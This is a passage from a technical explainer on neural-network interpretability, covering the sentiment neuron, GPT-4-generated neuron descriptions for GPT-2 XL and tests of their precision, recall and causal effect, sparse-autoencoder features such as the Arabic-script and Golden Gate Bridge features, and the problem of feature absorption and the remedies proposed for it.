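A simple model shows why the random sets do so well. Suppose a neuron's values form two bell curves of equal width, one for positive reviews and one for negative, and the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now add up $k$ such neurons whose errors are independent. The distance between the averages grows by a factor of $k$, but the width grows only by $\sqrt{k}$, so

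$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\, d}{2}\right)$$

The sentiment neuron's 88.5% accuracy on SST corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.4. A hundred neurons with a $d$ of 0.24 each would together match it if their errors were independent, although each alone would be right only 55% of the time. Nobody who looked through the top examples of one of these neurons would think of sentiment. Real neurons share some of their errors, so each would need a somewhat higher $d$ for the group to match the sentiment neuron.

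In the model, adding the sentiment neuron to the other 4,095 would have raised accuracy on SST from about 92% to about 97% if its errors had been independent of theirs. Adding it did not raise accuracy, so the other neurons together already carry its information about sentiment.

A neuron is predictive of a property if someone can guess the property from its activation alone. It is necessary for a task if performance drops without it. The sentiment neuron strongly predicts sentiment, but a classifier doesn't need it, because the same information is available elsewhere in the network. So the claim that almost all of the network's information about sentiment is in one neuron was wrong.

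This doesn't show that the network itself could do without the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it only from the classifier's input, after the network had read the review with all its neurons intact. In an LSTM, every neuron's output feeds into the next update of all the others, so the others may carry sentiment partly because they received it from this neuron. Testing whether the network needs the neuron would require holding it at a neutral value while the network reads and writes, then measuring how much worse the network predicts the next byte, which neither paper did.

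Other studies suggest that either answer is possible. In *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that BERT did not always use the information encoded in its neurons, although changing individual neurons did control its output to some extent. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019), a study of LSTMs that predict labels, found the same pattern as with the bed neuron in AlexNet: dropping an arbitrary neuron hardly affected overall accuracy, while dropping neurons specialized for one label clearly lowered accuracy on that label.

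### Adding one word to a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether the last words of a review have too much influence. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test review and ran the classifier that uses all 4,096 final values.

| Test set | Unaltered | Positive word added | Negative word added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.8% | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
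| Amazon | 91.4% | 77.1% | 48.0% |
| IMDB, one word | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.3% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

One extra word brought accuracy on SST's short sentences close to chance. It took ten extra words to do the same on IMDB, whose reviews are roughly ten times as long. When the researchers averaged each neuron over the whole text instead of taking its final value, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word.

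Some of these errors are debatable, since a short favourable sentence that ends in "Terrible" is no longer clearly favourable. The test also covers the whole set of neurons, not just the sentiment neuron. But the results fit Radford and colleagues' description of that neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. Such an estimate will predict a review's overall verdict only if the review ends with that verdict.

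In a more recent type of model, sentiment seems to be spread across multiple neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and looked for neurons that push the model's activations along it. Most neurons have little effect, but a few have a strong one. One seems to fire on "however" after something negative, another on negative words after a contraction of "not", and a third on phrases like "not hesitate". The paper calls these examples anecdotal. If they hold up, GPT-2 small has no single sentiment neuron, and several of its neurons handle particular ways a sentence can reverse its sentiment.

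### GPT-4 describes every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Finding the sentiment neuron took a team of researchers, and no team could go through a large model's neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. The model they examined was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Each neuron went through three steps:

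1. **Describe.** GPT-4 receives passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires for.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description and a set of passages without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

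Simulation is the clever part, because it turns a vague phrase into numbers that can be wrong. The team also had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in notes for a university class. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much the model's predictions change:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, s),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, \mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

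Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal predictions for text $x$, $m(x, s)$ its predictions with the simulated activations, and $m(x, \mu)$ its predictions with the neuron fixed at its average. $D$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions. A description scores 1 if replacing the real neuron with the simulated one leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulation does no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

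Few descriptions scored well. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and larger models.

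OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting ones. Some neurons might respond to many concepts, or to one for which people have no word. The descriptions also omit the effect of a neuron's firing. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Since a description records a correlation, even a high-scoring one might fail on unfamiliar text.

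The neurons the team picked out by hand were much more striking. They included neurons for similes, one for breaks in a pattern, and one nicknamed "don't stop". The researchers found many of the interesting ones by looking for neurons that a simple table of tokens could not explain. They also noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad.

Searching for directions instead of neurons improved the scores a lot. In layer 10, the team started from random directions and adjusted each one step by step to make it easier to describe. The average score was 0.718, better than about 98.5% of neurons. This fits the idea that concepts lie along directions involving several neurons. However, the search optimized the same score that the team reported, so part of the gain may have come from exploiting the score's weaknesses.

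### Testing the most confident descriptions

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had rated best. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total. Their results therefore apply to high-scoring descriptions in general, not just to those of the few neurons that OpenAI had put on display.

They built two sets of sentences for each description. To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. To look for false alarms, they searched a large text corpus for tokens that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the description. More than 95% of the sentences were valid in a manual check, and the researchers excluded mistaken and ambiguous cases.

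On average, the neurons fired for 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions (recall), and only 50% of the tokens that made them fire fitted those descriptions (precision). Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round. Recall was higher, at 78%, for descriptions of how a word is written, such as its spelling. The descriptions still scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with zero when they were paired with randomly chosen neurons.

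Some of the errors suggest a better label. GPT-4 described one neuron as firing for days of the week, but the neuron also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not fire for days that didn't follow "on". GPT-4 described another as firing for small or minor changes. When the researchers rewrote sentences so that a "negligible" impact became a "drastic" one, the neuron fired about as strongly, so it seems to track the size of a change, whether large or small. Of 100 descriptions with false alarms, at least six involved opposites like these. Most false alarms had no clear connection to the description but formed coherent concepts of their own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

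Each of these descriptions had a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues explain how that can happen. They say that GPT-4's score rests on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing for "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers. The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001", which happens with probability

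$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

where $p$ is the share of passages that contain it. If that is one passage in 1,000, the description gets a perfect score about 199 times in 200. Among the 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a relationship to appear. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that sampling top and random passages fails basic sanity checks, which test whether a metric notices missing or extra labels.

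The 50% precision needs the same caution as the figures for the curve detectors. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that a high-scoring description covered most of a neuron's strongest activity, so both findings could be true. The low recall is harder to excuse, because if a description names a category, the neuron should at least fire on ordinary members of it.

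### Swapping the neurons' activations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the causal role their descriptions imply, by exchanging activations between two prompts. They chose common concepts such as numbers, locations and verbs, which covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" while some of its neurons are set to the values they had for another country. If those neurons carry the location, the model should answer with the other country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts that the model could complete correctly.

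The researchers used three methods to choose which neurons to swap: GPT-4's confidence that the concept described them, random selection, and how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. On most tasks, GPT-4's choices worked about as well as random ones. For descriptions involving numbers, its choices did better than random, but still far worse than the neurons that best tracked the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the layer does carry the concept, but GPT-4's descriptions don't reliably identify which neurons carry it. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

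*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, treats causal tests like this as the most rigorous check on a description. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit a model. It is a weaker criticism of OpenAI's paper, because the researchers had already said that their descriptions left out a neuron's effects.

Huang and colleagues also used a small classifier to predict from several neurons together whether a concept was present. The table shows a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

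| Number of neurons | Neurons with matching descriptions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

One well-described neuron is twice as good as a random one, but 16 well-described neurons are only slightly better than 16 random ones. Donnelly and Roegiest had shown the same thing for sentiment, using hundreds of randomly chosen neurons. Information about a concept is spread so widely that a fairly small random set of neurons contains most of it.

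### Why a BERT neuron changes its meaning with the dataset

All these labels depend on the text chosen to run through the network. The sentiment datasets consist entirely of reviews, so they couldn't have revealed a second role for the sentiment neuron in recipes or news reports. The choice of text can badly mislead researchers. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to represent songs, dates or objects in pockets, depending on the text.

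Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the effect partly to the datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Quora questions resemble one another, as do Wikipedia sentences, so each dataset occupies its own region of the space. A neuron's top examples are the points in that region farthest along the neuron's axis, and they share a subject because neighbouring points represent similar sentences. In another dataset's region, the farthest points represent sentences about a different subject.

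Latitude works in a similar way. Most people in the northernmost villages of Italy speak German, and many in the northernmost part of Finland speak Sami. Someone who had seen only Italy might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking". Latitude is a real quantity, and the northernmost Italian villages do have something in common, but the label "German-speaking" describes the north of Italy rather than high latitude in general.

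The "neurons" in this study were the coordinates of BERT's final output for a marker at the start of each text. Unlike the neurons in AlexNet, they don't each pass through a function such as ReLU, so there is less reason to expect the individual axes to be more meaningful than other directions. The finding that random directions looked as meaningful as these neurons may therefore not apply to GPT-2 XL, but the warning about datasets does.

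### Tests in newer models

In newer models too, a high score for a neuron's description doesn't rule out a second role. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts and illustrates it on three neurons in a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Their descriptions had automated scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron whose description scored 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the one whose description scored 0.79 responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. These neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common this is. *NeuronScope* (2026) used AI agents to sort what activates a neuron into groups. In one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an early version of the method found about five groups per neuron. That number depends on how finely the method sorts, so the result is better evidence that neurons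 often need more than one description than that the typical neuron has five roles.

Some of these neurons are more selective when a higher threshold is used to count them as firing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) studied GPT-2 neurons that respond to several classes of text. Neuron 480 tends to respond at different strengths to different classes, so its activation still gives some information about which class is present. For neuron 675, the ranges overlap completely, so no threshold can separate the classes.

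Newer work also finds that neurons that predict a property aren't always necessary for producing it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary prose from AI-generated text. Removing such neurons often improved the literary quality of the model's writing. The paper suggests that some of them may suppress literary style. If so, a label based on what makes such a neuron fire would get its effect backwards.

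In other cases, removing a neuron has no visible effect because other neurons carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) trained a language model with unusually readable units, one of which distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit's output barely changed the model's predictions. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread the distinction over many units. It recommends removing the whole direction, which removes the information from all of them at once. Redundancy could also explain Donnelly and Roegiest's result for the sentiment neuron.

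Some behaviours do depend on very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found six neurons, spread over six layers, that matter for a model's use of "an" before a vowel. Removing them changed the model's predictions about as much as removing nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, while removing six random neurons had little effect. When the researchers instead removed every neuron in those layers except the six and four others that are always active, the model still made mostly the same predictions. The rest of the model was running normally, so the ten neurons weren't producing "an" by themselves. Still, the removal test is evidence that the six neurons are necessary as a group. There was never such evidence for the sentiment neuron, although choosing "an" is a much narrower job than tracking sentiment.

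## The Arabic script feature and others that can be checked against a rule

In the tests of GPT-4's descriptions, a person or a language model judged whether a word fitted its label. A short program can make that judgment for some concepts. The Unicode standard, which gives every character a number, puts Arabic letters in their own ranges, so a program can find the Arabic tokens among millions. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose several features for close study partly because such a rule was available.

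*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the neurons' activations and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. Feature 3450 in that dictionary fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use Arabic script.

### Scoring tokens for Arabic script

For each token, the researchers took a string $s$ made up of the token and some of the text before it, and calculated

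$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. If every character in $s$ is Arabic, the numerator on the right is 1. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so such a string is about 770 times as likely in Arabic text as in text generally. A single character from outside the Arabic ranges cuts the numerator to one in ten billion. The token's score is the highest value over strings of different lengths that end with that token.

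The rule is somewhat imprecise. It counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, so the researchers had to estimate how often each half-character occurs in Arabic script.

By this rule, 81% of the tokens that make feature 3450 fire are Arabic, over 600 times Arabic's share of the text. Most of the errors occur when the feature fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this could happen if the learned direction is at a slight angle to the right one.

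Recall is worse. In a random set of examples, feature 3450 missed the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", all five times it appeared. Another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a character takes up two tokens, feature 3450 usually fires only on the second, and a third feature fires on the first.

The paper gives no figure for recall, but it does report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the rule over 40 million tokens, and that sets a lower limit. Let $f$ be the activation and let $y$ be 1 for Arabic tokens and 0 for the rest. Both are nearly always zero, so their averages hardly affect the correlation $r$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

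$$r^2 \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f y]^2}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[y]} \le \frac{P(f > 0,\ y = 1)}{P(y = 1)} = \text{recall}$$

Recall is therefore at least about 0.74², or 55%, and probably higher, because variation in how strongly the feature fires on Arabic lowers the correlation but not recall.

### Effects, neurons and a second model

An autoencoder learns only to copy activations, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked this by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a rough estimate of how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The effect was close to zero for most tokens, but much higher for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the half-characters that begin them.

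Ablating the feature on real text made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and clamped the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. The autoencoder had no access to the model's outputs during training, so these results are independent evidence for the feature's label.

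None of the 512 neurons responds to Arabic script the way the feature does. Only one had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, of which 18 were in English, one in Cyrillic and one in Arabic. The neuron whose activations best match the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Superposition would explain this, since two languages seldom appear together. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative.

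The researchers then trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, with its own autoencoder. They looked for the feature in the second dictionary that best matched each of the four they had studied this way:

| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with its closest match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
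| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The second model's Arabic feature was, if anything, more precise at low activations. So the feature isn't an accident of one training run, though this was an easy test because the two models differ only in their random start.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the general method on another one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 92% of the features that fired reasonably often were spread over many neurons, like the Arabic one. Six of the first eight that Nanda looked at seemed to have a clear meaning, which is encouraging, though the sample is tiny. About 60% of the features in the dictionary almost never fired, and these made no apparent sense.

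### When the rule is worse than the feature

For DNA, the rule matches strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Its results differ from the DNA feature's fairly often, but in the examples Bricken and colleagues inspected, the feature was nearly always right. For instance, the rule misses "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also has misses, sometimes in the first few tokens of a sequence.

Base64 is a way of writing computer data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The researchers attribute the low correlation of 0.38 mostly to the rule, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. These use only the digits and the letters A to F, and the model has a separate feature for them.

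The base64 feature missed some base64 text because other features in the same dictionary covered it. A dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three that divided it between them, and one of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

One of the three features fires mainly on letters and another on digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. This is because the tokenizer normally merges two digits in a row into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is unlikely to be a digit.

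The third feature had no obvious rule. The researchers' first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the top examples of all three features, and only the third feature's contained stretches that decoded into ordinary text. The researchers hadn't thought to look for it, but the model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data.

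Splitting makes "the base64 feature" ambiguous, because what it fires on depends on the size of the dictionary. This needn't mislead anyone, as long as each of the narrower features has a pattern that a person can find and name, but the gaps in the next case have no such pattern.

### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

A word's first letter is as easy to check as its script. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its language model Gemma 2 2B. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word.

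They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the first letter directly from the activations. Then, for each letter, they found the feature that best matched the probe. No autoencoder's features did as well as the probe, so no single feature captured all the information about a letter that was in the activations. Autoencoders with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with many had the reverse.

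In one layer-3 autoencoder, feature 6510 looks like a good detector for words starting with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether feature 1085 had also replaced feature 6510 in representing that "short" starts with S. Its direction matches the probe's only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510's does, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally would, so its contribution along the probe's direction is similar. Ablating feature 1085 sharply lowered the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other feature had nearly as large an effect. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe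 before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. Feature 1085 therefore represents both the word and its first letter. The researchers call this feature absorption.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $u$ and "short" by a direction $v$, each of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "sun" contain $u$, and those for "short" are $u + v$. Absorption can then develop gradually:

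1. At the start, the autoencoder has one feature for $u$ and one for $v$. On "short", both fire with activation 1, and the copy is perfect.
2. Training tilts the output direction of the "short" feature slightly towards S, from $v$ to $v + \delta u$.
3. The S feature now has to supply only the remaining $(1-\delta)u$. Its encoder can arrange this with a negative weight on $v$, which makes its activation on "short" $(u - \delta v)\cdot(u + v) = 1 - \delta$.
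4. The copy is still perfect, because $(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$.
5. When $\delta$ reaches 1, the S feature is silent on "short". It still fires fully on "sun", whose activations contain no $v$.

If $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of tokens that are "short" and $p_{S}$ the share that start with S but aren't "short", the average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{S}$$

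This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the error stays at zero, so the penalty on active features pushes training towards full absorption. The penalty given earlier also counts the length of each feature's direction, which grows as the "short" feature tilts, but the penalty for "short" still falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this more general version in *C²R*. Training also favours absorption in autoencoders that allow a fixed number of features per token, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

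The argument applies only when one concept implies the other, as the word "short" implies starting with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them all. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the broader feature stopped firing whenever both were present. When the narrower feature came with the broader one only 95% of the time, the broader one still fired when both were present, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

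The penalty can also have the opposite effect and remove the narrow features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, whose directions share a "fruit" component. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, they calculate that one shared feature becomes cheaper than separate ones once $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

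where $k$ is the number of family members present at once and $\alpha$ measures how far each differs from the shared direction. A single shared feature saves $k-1$ penalties but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each member. In artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tried. They call this absorption too, though here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.

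### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

The absorption rate is the share of correctly probed words on which no main feature for the letter fires and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the answer. This undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features take over together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the information about the first letter from the word to the position where it gives its answer.

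Later studies mostly use the version of the absorption measure from SAEBench, a public set of tests for autoencoders. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, that version measures how much a feature contributes along the probe's direction rather than the effect of ablating it, so rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEBench and reports a high absorption rate, 0.49, for a standard design with about 65,000 features and an average of 40 active per token.

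Spelling might be unusually prone to absorption, since every word has a first letter and common words tend to get their own features, but Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a girl's name.

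Absorption doesn't explain every miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested all 26 letters and also found more absorption in larger, sparser dictionaries. But in one standard design with fewer than about 50 active features per token, the autoencoders had no feature that represented a given letter. The main features for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other feature had absorbed the rest.

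Gaps like these matter to anyone who wants to edit a model through its features. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by setting the feature for the true first letter to zero and raising the feature for another letter. With the best autoencoders this often worked, but the edit completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others.

### Recall on newly written texts

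Most concepts have no rule as simple as a first letter, but the test by Tian and colleagues doesn't need one. In their test, a language model writes new texts that imitate a feature's examples. They deliberately didn't show the language model a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because automatic descriptions were often too general.

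Some features that looked monosemantic had poor recall. Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with recall (0.24), which makes sense because they are based largely on texts where the feature fires. When the researchers looked at features with high recall but low interpretability scores, most seemed understandable and the scores seemed wrong.

Larger dictionaries did worse here too. Average recall was 92–94% in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 85–87% in those of about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given size, recall was higher when more features were active per token. Both trends remained after the researchers allowed for how often each feature fires.

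Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of the sampled features from the test in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the averages for whole dictionaries could be quite different. The trends are what absorption would produce, but the researchers didn't measure how many of the misses it caused. Their test could also fail to detect absorption, because a word that never activates the feature is unlikely to appear in the imitations.

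### Attempts to prevent absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features isn't enough, according to Chanin and colleagues, so later work has changed what the autoencoder learns to do. Bussmann and colleagues nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to copy the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The training error is the sum over all five sizes:

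$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the copy made from the first $m$ features. If the S feature is in the first group and the "short" feature in a later one, a silent S feature leaves an error in the smallest copy that the "short" feature can't repair. General features therefore have a reason to keep firing.

This reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at 40 active features per token. The standard design needed an average of three features to cover a letter, while the nested design needed one. However, the share of variance the copy explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

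Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty that compares many tokens at once. For each pair of features with similar directions, it takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared activations over a batch, and adds the two results. An invented batch of 100 S words, five of them "short", shows how this reverses the incentive:

| | Separate features | S absorbed into "short" |
|---|---|---|
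| Ordinary penalty | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 5√2 ≈ 102.1 |
| Batch penalty | √100 + √5 ≈ 12.2 | √95 + √10 ≈ 12.9 |

Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises the batch penalty. The proof that the batch penalty discourages absorption depends on how strong the general feature is compared with the specific one, and the required condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs checked. The paper reports less splitting and less absorption, with no loss in the quality of the copy.

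Other designs are meant to build the relationships between concepts into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with groups of them.

Nearly all this work measures absorption only on first letters, so a design could do well on spelling without fixing the problem elsewhere. The subspace paper also tests families of concepts. The nested design in particular calls for caution, because Tian and colleagues found that recall fell as the dictionary grew in all seven kinds of autoencoder they tested, including that one.

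## What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

A program can recognize Arabic letters but can't reliably tell whether a passage is about a particular bridge, so Templeton and colleagues needed another way to judge the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the most famous feature in the field. They had trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder, so its full name is 34M/31164353. Most people know it from Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that Anthropic steered with the feature, but the team also studied which inputs activate it.

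### Text, photographs and six languages

The feature's top examples come from two public collections of text, The Pile and Common Crawl. All five passages the team printed name the bridge. One also mentions the park beside it, and another mentions a structure that people often compare to it. These passages are among the 20 that activated the feature most strongly, so they don't show what it responds to when it fires more weakly.

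The feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is good evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet itself represents the bridge in similar ways in pictures and in words, because the autoencoder could not have learned that connection from text alone. But the researchers picked the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. These examples show that the feature can respond to images of the bridge, but not how often it does or how many other images activate it.

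The team also tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In all six, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary, so it clearly doesn't depend on the English words. Six sentences are very few for measuring recall, though. Even if they were a random sample of texts about the bridge, six hits out of six would be compatible with a recall of about 61%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. The sentences were also easy cases, since an encyclopedia article usually opens by naming its subject.

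### Scoring a thousand firings

To measure precision, the team collected about 1,000 firings of the feature and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, score each one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the text on which it fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to something close by |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage |
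| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. The feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. It also fired more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The researchers charted the scores against activation strength but didn't give an overall precision.

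"Scaling Monosemanticity" picked this feature and three others because their meanings seemed simple. That makes the language model's scores more trustworthy, since a model can easily tell whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Judging a less concrete subject, such as insincerity, would be much harder.

### An attempt to measure recall

Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the bridge is reliably present when the feature fires, and that changing the feature has the expected effect on the model. They didn't claim that the feature fires whenever the bridge is present. They said recall was harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. A feature might also represent something narrower than its examples suggest, and so miss many texts that fit its label.

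Two months later, three members of the same group described a different approach in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each snippet was to the labels of the four features. They then checked whether each feature fired anywhere in the snippets rated 9 or 10.

For the bridge, the search found too few snippets to work with, which is unsurprising because it covered only about 20 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues had found that a dictionary with N active features usually has a feature for a concept only if the concept occurs at least about once in every N tokens. The largest dictionary had around 12 million active features, so a concept near that limit would occur about once in every 12 million tokens, or only about twice in the whole search.

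The other three features, labelled brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions, didn't fire in most of the snippets that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated highly relevant. For example, the brain sciences feature didn't fire anywhere in a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back, and the tourist attractions feature didn't fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

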